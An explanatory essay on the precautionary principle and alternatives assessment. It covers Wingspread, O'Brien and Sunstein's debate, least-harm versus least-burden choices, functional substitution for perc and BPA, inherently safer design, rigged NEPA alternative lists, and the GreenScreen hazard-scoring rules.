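# Alternatives assessment and least-burdensome precaution

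## The idea and the objection it answers

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that call for or permit protective action against serious threats before anyone has proven the harm. Governments apply it mostly to pollution, chemicals, food and medicines, where damage is often irreparable by the time it is proven. The name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, on which West Germany founded its environmental policy in the 1970s. The treaty of the European Community later made it a basis of environmental policy, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), reported versions of it in at least fourteen international documents.

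Under one reading of the precautionary principle, people who suspect that an activity is harmful should compare it with other ways of meeting the same need and choose the least harmful feasible one. This structured comparison is called alternatives assessment. They should also restrict other people no more than the protection requires.

### Rio and Wingspread

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts: a threat of harm, uncertainty about that harm, and a measure against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, versions differ because they specify these parts differently, such as how serious the threat must be or how much evidence of it is required.

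Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states a modest version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as their reason for delaying "cost-effective" measures. It does not rule out other reasons for delay, so a government that postpones a measure because it costs too much for what it achieves has not violated the principle.

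In January 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) printed the full text. Under the Wingspread wording, people should take precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the damage would be serious or irreversible, and "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic and include an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

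A burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and to lose if one fails to supply it. Sunstein remarks that how much it matters who carries the burden depends on what that party has to show. If they have to show complete safety, nobody can ever meet the burden. Carolyn Raffensperger described a different requirement in the fact sheet she wrote to accompany the statement. Proponents would have to demonstrate that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative was available. That is still a heavy burden, but evidence can bear on it because it concerns how the technology compares with the alternatives.

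The United States' National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major projects, and the regulations under the Act describe the comparison of reasonable alternatives as the heart of that statement. According to *Beyond Trade Offs*, by the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group, the Wingspread participants included the clause on alternatives because they had long experience with comparisons of this kind. The network adds that a choice between two evils is often a false one, and that a range of options can remove the need to make it.

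### Is the harm necessary?

Regulators of chemicals distinguish hazard, exposure and risk. Hazard is a chemical's capacity to harm, exposure is contact with the chemical, and risk is the chance and size of the resulting harm. A tank of acid behind a locked steel door is a grave hazard but a small risk as long as the door holds. A risk assessment combines estimates of hazard and exposure, and regulators usually use it to decide whether the risk is low enough to permit.

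Mary O'Brien, a botanist who worked through most of the 1980s as staff scientist for an Oregon coalition against pesticides, came to believe that risk assessors were wrong to ask how much harm is acceptable. She wanted decision-makers to ask whether the harm is necessary, given what else could do the job. In *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (O'Brien 2000), she argued for replacing expert assessment of the risks of a few options with public assessment of many. She put the rule most briefly as "no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives".

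Part of O'Brien's case concerns what risk assessors can know. In a talk to risk analysts in December 2001, published as the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment*, she described a lawsuit over a federal plan to spray insecticides against gypsy moths. The risk calculation for one of them, carbaryl, combined about ten estimates. The plan assumed that five per cent of the carbaryl on exposed skin would pass through it. She found a study of human volunteers that had measured more than 70 per cent, and this change alone raises the absorbed dose at least fourteenfold. She calculated that the risk could be orders of magnitude higher with better-supported figures in several places. The judge called this nitpicking, though her side won on other grounds.

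Her other example is dacthal, a herbicide that had seeped into wells in eastern Oregon at up to 431 micrograms per litre. Draft federal guidance put the safe level at 500. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a figure of 3,500, based on the same 1963 rat study. The new formula assumed a 70-kilogram adult instead of a 20-kilogram child, and a safety factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Those two changes alone would have made the limit 35 times higher, so something else in the formula must have lowered it, which O'Brien doesn't mention. She is an advocate and chose both cases from her own disputes, so they don't show how often assessments go wrong this way, but they do explain why she gave up trying to correct the numbers.

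The rest of O'Brien's case would hold even if risk calculations were perfectly accurate. In an essay in the magazine *Wild Earth* (winter 1992/93), she asked how anyone could decide an acceptable risk on someone else's behalf, and whether a permit under which one cancer is expected in every 100,000 people was not premeditated murder. She also objected that assessors study "business-as-usual" and never how business could be done differently. The two objections are connected because a person exposed to a chemical might accept a small risk in return for some benefit. If a harmless method would have done the same work at a reasonable price, the risk brought no added benefit, and being small doesn't justify it.

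O'Brien uses a forestry case to show that comparing alternatives can change a decision. Her coalition had won five court rulings against federal land agencies' herbicide plans in the Pacific Northwest, the last of which stopped all Forest Service herbicide spraying in Washington and Oregon. The Forest Service then asked the coalition what it would take to stay out of court. The coalition asked it to drop its risk analysts, whom the coalition regarded as pesticide advocates, and to develop a credible plan that used as little herbicide as possible and consider it alongside the others. Over two years, foresters who already managed land without herbicides supplied much of the detail. The Forest Service finally chose a plan that closely resembled the low-herbicide one. Because the agency considered that option only after an injunction, the case is weaker evidence for what an agency would do if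 it were merely advised to look at alternatives.

Branden Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency who had worked with risk assessors for years, largely accepted O'Brien's complaints about risk assessment in his 2001 review of *Making Better Environmental Decisions*. But he argued that nearly all of these defects afflict any attempt to predict harm, including alternatives assessment. Comparing several options on several dimensions gives interested parties more figures to distort, he wrote, and a company can stall during a long comparison just as it can over a risk estimate. He also pointed out that O'Brien makes risk assessment one of the steps in comparing alternatives.

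This last point narrows the dispute considerably. Risk estimates are still used, but to rank several options against each other rather than to certify that one is safe. When the options are similar, ranking them is easier than certifying one, because an error that inflates every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order. Johnson reported that reputable assessors consider relative risk the best use of risk assessment, and he expected that reviewing more than one option would, on balance, improve decisions. But he expected a smaller improvement than O'Brien did, and he doubted that the better option would be as obvious as she supposed.

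### Why early action is not enough

Many definitions of precaution don't include comparing an activity with its alternatives. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, John Applegate finds two policies at the principle's core: preventive controls, and restrictions on activities with uncertain but potentially serious effects until the uncertainty is largely gone. That core doesn't cover how people should meet the need the activity served in the meantime.

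Tickner and Geiser (2004), in *The precautionary principle stimulus for solutions- and alternatives-based environmental policy*, saw this gap as the main weakness of the usual definition of precaution, which consists of early action and a reversed burden of proof. They argued that precaution with only those two components stays "primarily reactive". The regulator restricts a product only after a company has brought it out and someone has come to suspect it, and then everyone waits for the company's evidence. If the restriction holds, users still need something that does the same job, and they will turn to the most readily available substitute, which may be something nobody has examined. Tickner and Geiser wanted environmental science to spend less effort on predicting how bad a situation will become and more on finding what could replace its cause. They expected this to stimulate innovation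 and to place the burden more effectively on those who create the risk. They also admitted that it would require research funding, better tools and a commitment from government.

The idea was already in circulation in 2001, when *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Science* listed exploring alternatives as one of four central components of precaution, along with early action, shifting the burden of proof, and public participation.

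O'Brien had made a related complaint about where decisions start. In what she called a harm-driven process, people first ask whether an activity is harmful enough to trigger the precautionary principle, and answering that requires a risk assessment in all but name. In her goal-driven process, they start from something the public wants, such as nearly eliminating childhood asthma, and ask which ways of achieving it do the least damage. Nobody has to decide whether to "invoke" precaution, because every choice goes through the same comparison.

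Massachusetts had been running a scheme of roughly this kind since 1989. Joel Tickner described it to the state's legislators in 1997, in testimony that Raffensperger and colleagues reprinted. The Toxics Use Reduction Act covers some 900 industrial chemicals. Every two years, firms that use large enough quantities must work out what each chemical does for them and analyse the technical, financial, environmental and safety merits of viable alternatives. They do not have to adopt any of them. Between 1990 and 1995 the firms' toxic emissions nevertheless fell by more than two-thirds, their chemical waste by 30 per cent and their use of the chemicals by 20 per cent, and industry saved some 15 million dollars. These figures compare Massachusetts only with its own past, so part of the fall may have other causes. The savings suggest that firms had been passing over cheaper methods because nothing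 had made them look.

### The paralysis objection

In her 2001 talk, O'Brien quoted Tom Webster of Boston University as saying that humanity would have said no to agriculture if precaution had been the guiding principle. Nearly everything people do harms something, and Sunstein based the best-known objection to the precautionary principle on this fact.

Sunstein accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle. He called the Rio wording sensible and thought such statements were truisms, useful against people who demand certainty before they will act. He objected to a strong version, under which the mere possibility of a risk to people or nature obliges the government to regulate, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. To be fair to its defenders, he added that the risk must pass some minimal test of scientific plausibility. His complaint was that such a principle "leads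 in no direction at all", rather than that it wastes money.

Drug approval is one of his examples. A government that requires long testing before a medicine reaches the market protects patients from poorly tested drugs. It also keeps good drugs from patients who need them during the years of testing, and some of those patients will die. A government that requires little testing gets good drugs to patients sooner but exposes them to more unsafe ones. Both policies carry a plausible threat of serious harm, so a principle that forbids such threats forbids both, along with every policy in between.

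A rule is prohibitory if it forbids any option that poses a plausible serious threat. If every option, including doing nothing, poses such a threat, a prohibitory rule forbids them all. Sunstein offers two main reasons to think that this happens often. Restrictions can deprive people of benefits that would have saved lives, as when they delay a drug. They can also create or increase other dangers, which writers on regulation call countervailing risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The objection depends only on there being a plausible threat on each side, so Sunstein does not have to show that the benefits of a drug or a reactor outweigh its dangers, and he is careful not to claim that they do.

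If the principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it useful. Sunstein's explanation is that people who apply it notice only some of the dangers, typically those that are new, memorable or caused by human action. The principle seems to give them an answer because they have overlooked the rest.

Sunstein quotes the Wingspread statement twice in the opening pages of his article, but both times he stops after the sentence on the burden of proof and leaves out the one requiring an examination of alternatives. A comparative rule ranks the available options and selects one that no other option beats, so it does not forbid an option merely for being dangerous. Whether that is enough to answer his objection depends on how the ranking works.

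### Least harm and least burden

Comparison enters precaution in two places, and the two give different instructions. O'Brien, Tickner and Geiser have in mind someone who must meet a need and wants to do the least harm. Such a person chooses among feasible alternatives. An alternative is feasible if it works technically, if people can obtain it, and if it costs no more than a limit that the decision-maker has stated. Writing r for the risk an option leaves and c for its cost, the least-harm choice is:

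minimise r, subject to c ≤ the cost limit.

A regulator who restricts other people faces the mirror image of this problem. The authority first settles how much protection it wants and then looks for the restriction that costs those restricted least among the restrictions that reach this level. That restriction is the least-burdensome measure, a requirement that American chemicals law once stated in almost the same words. The European Commission took a related line in its guidelines on precaution of 2000, which Sunstein discusses: measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection. The least-burden choice is:

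minimise c, subject to r ≤ the risk target.

If a workshop cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent, ventilation would reduce the workers' exposure, but the solvent would be just as toxic. Switching to a less toxic solvent would reduce the hazard itself.

| Option | Risk left | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 9 | 0 |
| Ventilation | 4 | 1 |
| Substitute solvent | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the cost limit is 7 and the risk target is 5. All three options fall within the cost limit, and the substitute leaves the least risk, so it is the least-harm choice. Only ventilation and the substitute reach the risk target, and ventilation is cheaper, so it is the least-burden choice. The two rules can therefore lead to different choices even when people apply them correctly to the same facts.

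Neither way of choosing weighs risk against cost. The least-harm choice would still be the substitute if it left a risk of 3.9, even though it would then remove only a tenth of a unit more risk than ventilation for five more units of cost. The least-burden choice would still be ventilation if the substitute cost only 1.1, even though the substitute would then be much safer for almost no extra cost. Someone who weighed the two would choose the substitute here whenever they valued removing a unit of risk at more than five-thirds of a unit of cost, because the substitute removes three more units of risk than ventilation for five more units of cost.

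The outcome therefore depends heavily on the two limits. If the cost limit drops to 5 and the risk target is unchanged, both choices are ventilation. If the risk target tightens to 3 and the cost limit stays at 7, both are the substitute. With a cost limit of 5 and a risk target of 3, ventilation misses the risk target and the substitute exceeds the cost limit, so the workshop has to relax one limit, find a fourth option or stop cleaning parts this way.

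## Stating the need and listing the options

The workshop had only three options because it started from its solvent. It would have had a longer list if it had started from the solvent's job of getting grease off metal parts. *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, 2015) describes what real firms did when regulators restricted some chlorinated degreasing solvents. The firms, most of them small or medium-sized, looked for another chemical that worked as well at a similar cost, and many of the replacements were about as toxic as the originals. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which the state set up under its 1989 act, asked instead how a firm could get clean parts. Its list included water-based cleaning, ultrasonic cleaning and ways of cutting metal that make degreasing unnecessary.

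An alternatives assessment begins with a statement of function, which describes what people use a substance, product or system for in terms general enough that something else could do the same job. The assessor then lists the ways to perform that function, and nobody can choose an option missing from that list, however careful the later steps are.

### Three levels of function

Tickner and colleagues call this approach functional substitution and describe function at three levels. Chemical function is what a molecule does because of its structure. In the thermal paper of shop receipts, bisphenol A (BPA) passes protons to a dye, which then shows its colour. A search at this level is for another proton donor, and the most convenient is bisphenol S, which is so similar in structure that it may mimic oestrogen about as strongly as BPA does. A chemist could look for a proton donor that is unlikely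 to mimic oestrogen, but the person looking for the replacement is often a product formulator who wants one that works in the existing recipe.

End-use function is what the chemical contributes to a particular product or process. Manufacturers add phthalates to some food wrap to make it flexible. They need a flexible film that protects food, and low-density polyethylene is flexible without any additive.

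At the highest level, function is a service, such as protection from fire or microbes. Designers can then change the whole system or ask whether anyone needs the service. Soap makers have added the antimicrobial triclosan to hand soap, though ordinary soap and water may do as well in most uses. San Francisco adopted an ordinance under which, according to the Science and Environmental Health Network, city officials routinely consider whether a product is necessary as well as whether it is safe.

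Moving up the levels lengthens the list but makes the options harder to compare. Two solvents used in the same machine expose the same workers in much the same way, but a new material or process may replace a toxic hazard with a physical one, or use more energy. Tickner and colleagues acknowledge this tension and give no rule for resolving it. One of their examples suggests that people should state the function at the highest level at which they have the power to act. A company that makes food cans can only look for another lining to replace BPA, while the food processor that buys the cans could switch to different packaging. A government can usually state the function more broadly than a firm can.

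Each use of a chemical also needs its own list of options. Formaldehyde is a glue in building products, a preservative in medical laboratories and a thickener in nail polish, and no single substitute is likely to replace it in all three. When the Massachusetts legislature asked TURI in 2005 to study alternatives to five chemicals, TURI compared alternatives for 16 separate uses.

### Perchloroethylene in dry cleaning

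One of the five was perchloroethylene, or perc, a solvent that dry cleaners use because it removes grease without swelling or shrinking the fibres, as water can. The EPA considers it likely to cause cancer in humans. A search for alternatives gives different results at each level.

| Level | What people need | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical function | A liquid other than water that dissolves grease | High-flash hydrocarbons, acetal, propylene glycol ethers, cyclic siloxane, n-propyl bromide, liquid carbon dioxide |
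| End use | A clean, undamaged garment | Professional wet cleaning |
| Service | Presentable clothes | Washable fabrics, airing and spot cleaning, less frequent cleaning |

The first two rows contain the seven options in TURI's *Assessment of Alternatives to Perchloroethylene for the Dry Cleaning Industry* (2012). TURI reasonably left out the third row because it wrote the assessment for dry cleaners, who don't choose the fabric of their customers' suits. That reason wouldn't apply to a clothing manufacturer.

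The six solvents all dissolve grease, but they differ in toxicity, the equipment they need and their effects on clothes. N-propyl bromide can damage the nervous system, so a cleaner who adopted it would replace one toxic solvent with another. Liquid carbon dioxide requires a machine that can hold it under high pressure. In tests reported in *Evaluation of Glycol Ether as an Alternative to Perchloroethylene in Dry Cleaning*, glycol ether removed both water-based and oil-based stains and was safer than perc for most fabrics. But it impaired zips, and perc caused less shrinkage and less greying of wool.

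Professional wet cleaning uses water and detergent in computer-controlled machines, followed by equipment that restores the garment's shape. TURI's case study *Eliminating the Use of Toxic Chemicals in Dry Cleaning* found that wet cleaning cost $1,841 a year less than perc. Operations cost $2,009 less, equipment $544 less and electricity $467 less, but water cost $378 more, sewerage $441 more and "performance" $360 more. Without the saving on operations, wet cleaning would have cost $168 a year more than perc, so a shop with different operating costs could easily find wet cleaning more expensive.

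Another TURI case study, *Best Neighborhood Care Dry Cleaners Cost Analysis* (2012), explains that performance in these accounts means the cost of garments that the shop has to send to another cleaner. At this shop, in Medford, the number of these garments gradually fell to zero, which is good evidence that wet cleaning could handle what its customers brought in. The shop spent $26,112 a year on wet cleaning, half of it on oil. Its accounts cannot show a saving over perc because it had previously been only a drop-off point. A $16,000 matching grant helped pay for the conversion.

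Help seems to matter when businesses adopt an alternative. *The viability of professional wet cleaning as a pollution prevention alternative* reports that cleaners who switched at demonstration sites kept their customers, maintained their standard of service and lowered their operating costs. The study called the demonstration project crucial because it helped develop supporting infrastructure that the trade had lacked. Without that support, a cleaner who knew about wet cleaning could still have found it hard to adopt.

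Some cleaners may not have had wet cleaning on their list of options. At a trade show in New Orleans in June 2013, the Drycleaning & Laundry Institute collected figures from industry representatives on the cycle time and cost of each solvent it compared. Massachusetts passed the figures on to its cleaners in the *Dry Cleaners Environmental Certification Comparative Analysis* (2013), with a warning that they did not include wet cleaning. A cleaner who relied on the trade figures alone would have compared only solvents.

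Federal policy on perc is unsettled. In December 2024 the EPA issued a rule that phases perc out of dry cleaning over ten years, and in July 2025 it invited comments on whether to change the rule. According to National Law Review's *EPA Extends Certain Compliance Dates for PCE and CTC Risk Management Rules* (2026), the agency particularly wanted comments on how well the alternatives perform in industrial dry cleaning and what workplace controls could achieve there. In July 2026, before it had finished reconsidering the rule, the EPA postponed several deadlines for protecting workers who still use perc.

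### Inherently safer design

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, came to a similar idea through industrial accidents. In 1974 a cloud of leaking cyclohexane exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Kletz argued in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978) that engineers should try to remove a hazard before they add equipment to contain it. Engineers now group the ways to remove hazards under four headings: minimise the quantity of a dangerous substance, substitute a safer one, moderate the conditions (by diluting or chilling the substance, for example), or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong.

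The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, shows what such a list might have contained. Methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical, and stored tens of tonnes of it, as an intermediate in producing carbaryl, the insecticide in O'Brien's lawsuit. Storage was convenient but not essential, since a plant can use methyl isocyanate almost as fast as it makes it. Another route to carbaryl combines the same starting materials in a different order and never produces methyl isocyanate, though it still requires the poison gas phosgene. Minimising, moderating and simplifying all leave the original chemical in use, so someone who searched only for a replacement would overlook them.

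In 2024 the EPA made this kind of search compulsory for part of American industry. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the proposal to undo most of that duty, describes its three parts:

- Oil refineries, chemical manufacturers and similar plants whose processes fall in the most demanding tier of the agency's accident rules must analyse safer technologies. They consider inherently safer designs along with passive barriers such as blast walls, active devices such as alarms, and procedures such as checklists.
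- Some of these plants must also assess whether the inherently safer designs are practicable. The requirement applies to those within a mile of another such plant, to refinery units that use hydrogen fluoride, and to those that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
- The plants in this smaller group must then put in place at least one practicable passive measure, or active and procedural measures that protect about as well.

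The proposal, published in February 2026, would abolish all three parts for existing plants. New processes in the top tier would still need the first analysis, whatever the industry. This makes some sense, because changing a design costs far less than rebuilding a plant.

The EPA justifies the change by citing a lack of data showing that the duty prevents accidents. In 2019 it abolished an earlier version after finding that places with similar rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. In 2022 it concluded that New Jersey, which has such a rule, had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to show whether the rule worked. The agency now adds that reported accidents nationwide fell from 147 at 12,396 facilities in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023, or from about 1.2 to 0.7 per hundred facilities. This drop suggests that safety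 was improving without the duty, but it doesn't measure what the duty would add, because plants don't have to comply until 10 May 2027.

At a 3 per cent discount rate, the EPA expects plants to save $168.7 million a year by not having to install the measures, $27 million by not assessing practicability and $18.5 million by not doing the first analysis, which lists the options. That analysis accounts for less than a tenth of the total savings. If cost was the main concern, the agency could have kept the requirement to search for options and dropped the requirement to install any, which is roughly how the Massachusetts act works.

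The 2024 duty is still formally law. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), published on 7 August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, dated 24 September, the environmental law group Earthjustice still described the changes as proposed. A court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold while the EPA finishes its revisions, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026).

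### How a list can be rigged

An agency or company that has already made its choice can write the list of options to favor that choice. The National Environmental Policy Act has produced more evidence of this than chemicals law, because opponents of federal projects have spent half a century challenging such lists in court.

An agency can state its purpose so narrowly that only the favoured option fits. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration had approved an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, for a cargo company that wanted to move its hub there from Fort Wayne, Indiana. The agency defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and studied only two options in detail: approving the expansion and doing nothing. Clarence Thomas, then an appeals judge, wrote that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that it settles the outcome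 in advance, but he accepted this goal, partly because Toledo wanted the hub for its own economy. A dissenting judge thought the agency had deferred too readily to the company's choice of site.

*Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) had the opposite outcome. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never seriously examined supplying each from a different one. The court held that this broke the law. Both places needed water, but a single source was only one way of providing it, and the Corps had made it part of the need. The words "in Toledo" similarly restricted the purpose in the earlier case, but the people of Toledo really did want the project to be there, so whether a purpose is too narrow can depend on whose purpose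 it is.

A long list of options can also be rigged. In *California v. Block* (1982), the Forest Service had considered eleven ways of dividing 62 million acres of roadless forest between wilderness and other uses. Three of these, including making all of the land wilderness and making none of it wilderness, were only points of reference. None of the other eight would have made more than about a third of the land wilderness. The court found the range inadequate because the agency had assumed from the start that much of the land should be open to development.

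Assessors often treat the option of doing nothing as a baseline with no harms of its own. This makes it look better than it is, because other people will respond to a refusal and their responses can cause harm. In 1981 guidance, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality gave the example of an agency that refuses permission for a railway to a factory. If the owner builds a road instead, the assessment of "no action" should include the extra lorry traffic.

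Congress wrote part of this into the Act in 2023. An agency must now consider a reasonable range of technically and economically feasible alternatives that meet the purpose and need of the proposal. It must also analyse any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. The amendment requires a brief statement of the purpose but doesn't limit how narrowly the agency may define it. Since the Act now requires agencies to consider only options that meet the purpose, its wording matters even more than before. The Council withdrew its regulations under the Act in 2025, including the passage describing alternatives as the heart of the statement, so agencies now rely on the Act and their own procedures.

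The courts have also become less likely to intervene. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah. The dispute was about which effects the agency had to study, but the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the whole review, including which alternatives are feasible, as long as their choices fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. It added that a flaw in the review need not invalidate the project's approval. The basic rule of *Busey* and *Simmons*, that a purpose can be unreasonably narrow, still stands, but challengers will find it harder to persuade a judge that a particular purpose is too narrow.

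### When a list is too short, and when to stop

A reviewer can often tell that a list of options is too short without knowing which options are missing. The quickest check is to read the statement of function and strike out any words that name a technology, a place or the present product. If this allows new options that would serve the people who have the need just as well, those words had excluded them. The reviewer can then look at how the options differ. Six solvents, or eight plans that all develop most of a forest, are variations on one idea. The list is also suspect if every rival to the favoured option fails for a reason known before it was listed, or if "no action" has no entry for harm.

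Who wrote the list also matters. The National Academies' *Scoping, Problem Formulation, and Identifying Alternatives* advises assessors to involve people the decision will affect, because even a multidisciplinary team may not fully understand the options or the barriers to adopting them. In O'Brien's case, the foresters who already managed land without herbicides supplied the missing knowledge to the Forest Service.

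None of this justifies searching indefinitely. While the search goes on, the original harm usually continues. In the workshop, carrying on leaves a risk of 9 and the substitute solvent a risk of 1. Suppose these are yearly figures and the owner puts off the switch for a year to look for something better. The delay costs 8 units of risk. Even a perfectly safe discovery would save only 1 unit a year over the substitute, so the workshop would have to use it for eight years to make up for the delay. More generally, if the present practice leaves a risk of r₀ a year, the best option found so far r₁, and the option still to be found r₂, a delay of t years pays off only after

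t × (r₀ − r₁) / (r₁ − r₂) years of use.

The safer the best known option is, the longer it takes for a better one to make up for the harm caused by delay. If the substitute left a risk of 6 instead of 1, a harmless option found after a year's search would make up for that year's delay in six months. The formula assumes that the search succeeds, and it leaves out financial costs. It also assumes that the owner cannot switch to the substitute and keep looking, although owners often can unless the first switch requires expensive machinery.

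Assessors can also shorten the search without biasing it. In its 1981 guidance, the Council noted that a wilderness plan could protect any share of a forest, from none to all, so the number of alternatives is infinite. It advised agencies to study a handful of shares spread across the whole range. The Supreme Court set another kind of limit in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), when it refused to fault an agency for failing to consider every imaginable alternative. Critics who want an agency to consider another option have to describe it well enough for the agency to examine it. This is fair when the critics know the industry, but neighbours of a chemical plant may have no way of knowing what else its engineers could build.

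## Comparing harms when the data are incomplete

The workshop owner could choose between ventilation and a new solvent because each had a single figure for the remaining risk. People who compare real chemicals almost never have such figures. They may have a cancer study in rats for one chemical, a computer estimate for another and nothing for a third, and they still have to decide which is the least harmful. How they treat the missing results can determine which chemical they choose.

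### Hazards, exposure and life cycles

*A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (U.S. National Research Council, 2014) draws on ten earlier frameworks and sets out thirteen steps, from identifying the chemical of concern to replacing it. The middle steps compare harms.

Assessors start with physical and chemical properties, such as how well a chemical dissolves in water. This information is cheap to get, and it suggests where the chemical will end up and which harms to look for. They then go through the hazard endpoints, which are harmful effects or properties such as cancer, damage to a developing foetus or toxicity to fish. Two endpoints describe what happens to the chemical itself. Persistence is how long it lasts in the environment, and bioaccumulation is how much it builds up in living things.

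For human health, the National Academies advise assessors to rate each hazard as high, medium or low, and to record separately whether they are highly, moderately or barely certain of that rating. Assessors should also mark the endpoints that have no data, then try to fill these gaps with cell tests and computer models. The record of certainty is easy to lose, and a purchasing manager who receives only the hazard ratings can't tell a "low" based on a rough model from a "low" based on several good studies.

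Only four of the ten earlier frameworks included exposure. The committee added a step that checks whether people and wildlife would have about the same contact with the alternative as with the original. If so, assessors can compare the hazards directly. If not, they may need to study exposure in more detail, since lower exposure can offset a hazard. The committee's example is replacing a chemical that poisons aquatic life with one that is also somewhat toxic to it but breaks down quickly.

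The committee also wanted assessors to consider harms beyond those to the product's users, since an alternative might be safer for the customer but worse for the people who make it or live near the landfill. If the options seem likely to differ in this way, assessors can carry out a full life-cycle assessment, which adds up the energy and materials that each option consumes and releases. The committee included social effects, such as child labour, among these harms.

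To count as safer, an alternative must be no worse than the original on the problem that prompted the assessment, and it must do less harm overall. The National Research Council concedes that the first condition could exclude an option that is much better in every other respect. It lets whoever commissions the assessment define "less harm overall", since that is a value judgement. It doesn't say how they should treat missing data, but it asks them to decide before the comparison begins, which makes it harder to choose a method that favours a particular product.

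### How GreenScreen scores a chemical

The non-profit Clean Production Action publishes GreenScreen, a method with a fixed rule for missing data. GreenScreen grew partly out of frustration with the EPA's method for comparing chemicals. According to Rossi (2009), the EPA's method presented the hazards clearly but deliberately did not indicate which alternative was preferable.

Clean Production Action's *GreenScreen for Safer Chemicals Hazard Assessment Guidance* (2026) has assessors rate a chemical on 20 endpoints, on a scale that runs from very low to very high. They print a rating in bold if they are confident of it and in italics if they are not. Five endpoints form "Group I", which carries the most weight: cancer, genetic damage, harm to reproduction, harm to development, and endocrine activity, meaning interference with hormones. Assessors then convert the ratings into one of four benchmarks.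 The main routes to each are:

| Benchmark | Ratings that put a chemical there |
|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | High on any Group I endpoint, or persistent, bioaccumulative and seriously toxic at once |
| 2 | Moderate on any Group I endpoint, or highly persistent and at least moderately toxic |
| 3 | Moderate on some other endpoint, such as skin irritation or flammability |
| 4 (best) | Low on every endpoint that counts |

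Assessors work down from the top and stop at the first row that fits, so one high rating for cancer puts a chemical in Benchmark 1 however good its other ratings are. This spares them from deciding how to weigh flammability against cancer risk, but it also gives a chemical with one high Group I rating the same score as a chemical with five.

Assessors may record a data gap only after looking for measurements on the chemical itself, measurements on similar chemicals and estimates from models. The gaps that remain can lower the score. Clean Production Action accepts data on a single endpoint for Benchmark 1, the worst score, because one confirmed serious hazard is enough to put a chemical there. Each better benchmark requires more data. If the known ratings would earn a chemical Benchmark 3 but its data meet only the requirements for Benchmark 2, it gets Benchmark 2, with the letters DG to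 show that gaps lowered the score.

Assessors also report the score the chemical would get if every missing rating were the highest possible hazard. The guidance includes a sample table for a chemical with no rating for cancer or acute poisoning. The chemical's moderate ratings for development and endocrine activity put it in Benchmark 2. In the worst case, it would have a high rating for cancer and fall to Benchmark 1.

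These rules apply only to data gaps in listed endpoints. The April 2026 edition added ozone depletion and global warming, but for now neither affects the score, so damaging the ozone layer still doesn't worsen a refrigerant's score. The method in effect treats every chemical as harmless on any endpoint that is unlisted or doesn't count toward the score.

### Bisphenol A in receipts

The EPA's study of alternatives to BPA in shop receipts is the best-known test of such comparisons. The agency published an action plan on BPA in March 2010, and that July it brought together paper makers, chemical companies, retailers and environmental groups to study alternatives. It chose receipts partly because the BPA in them isn't bound into a plastic, so it is more likely to reach people who handle the paper.

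The EPA's *Bisphenol A Alternatives in Thermal Paper* (2015) compared BPA with 19 chemicals that could do the same job in the same paper. The agency mentioned redesigned paper, other printing systems and electronic receipts as other options but did not compare them.

It found "no clearly safer alternatives to BPA". Most of the substitutes had moderate or high hazard ratings for human health or aquatic toxicity. Very few of the chemicals had measurements for every endpoint, so the agency filled many gaps with estimates. All 20 chemicals, including BPA, got a moderate rating for cancer, so that endpoint couldn't help anyone choose between them. The ratings for BPA, bisphenol S (BPS) and a urea urethane compound called UU show why there was no clear best choice.

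| Endpoint | BPA | BPS | UU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Genetic damage | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Harm to development | High | Moderate | Low |
| Harm from repeated doses | Moderate | High | Low |
| Long-term aquatic toxicity | High | Moderate | Low |
| Persistence | Very low | Moderate | Very high |
| Endocrine activity | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

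UU looks best on most endpoints, but it would stay in the environment far longer than BPA. BPS is better than BPA on developmental and aquatic toxicity but worse on repeated-dose toxicity, genetic damage and persistence.

The last row mattered most to many people because concern about BPA centred on its interference with hormones. The EPA described the available hormone data in words but gave no ratings. Baier-Anderson (2015), an EPA scientist, explained in *Design for the Environment Partnership to Evaluate Alternatives to Bisphenol A* that most chemicals lacked data on emerging concerns such as endocrine disruption, and that scientists had not agreed on how to rank the hazard.

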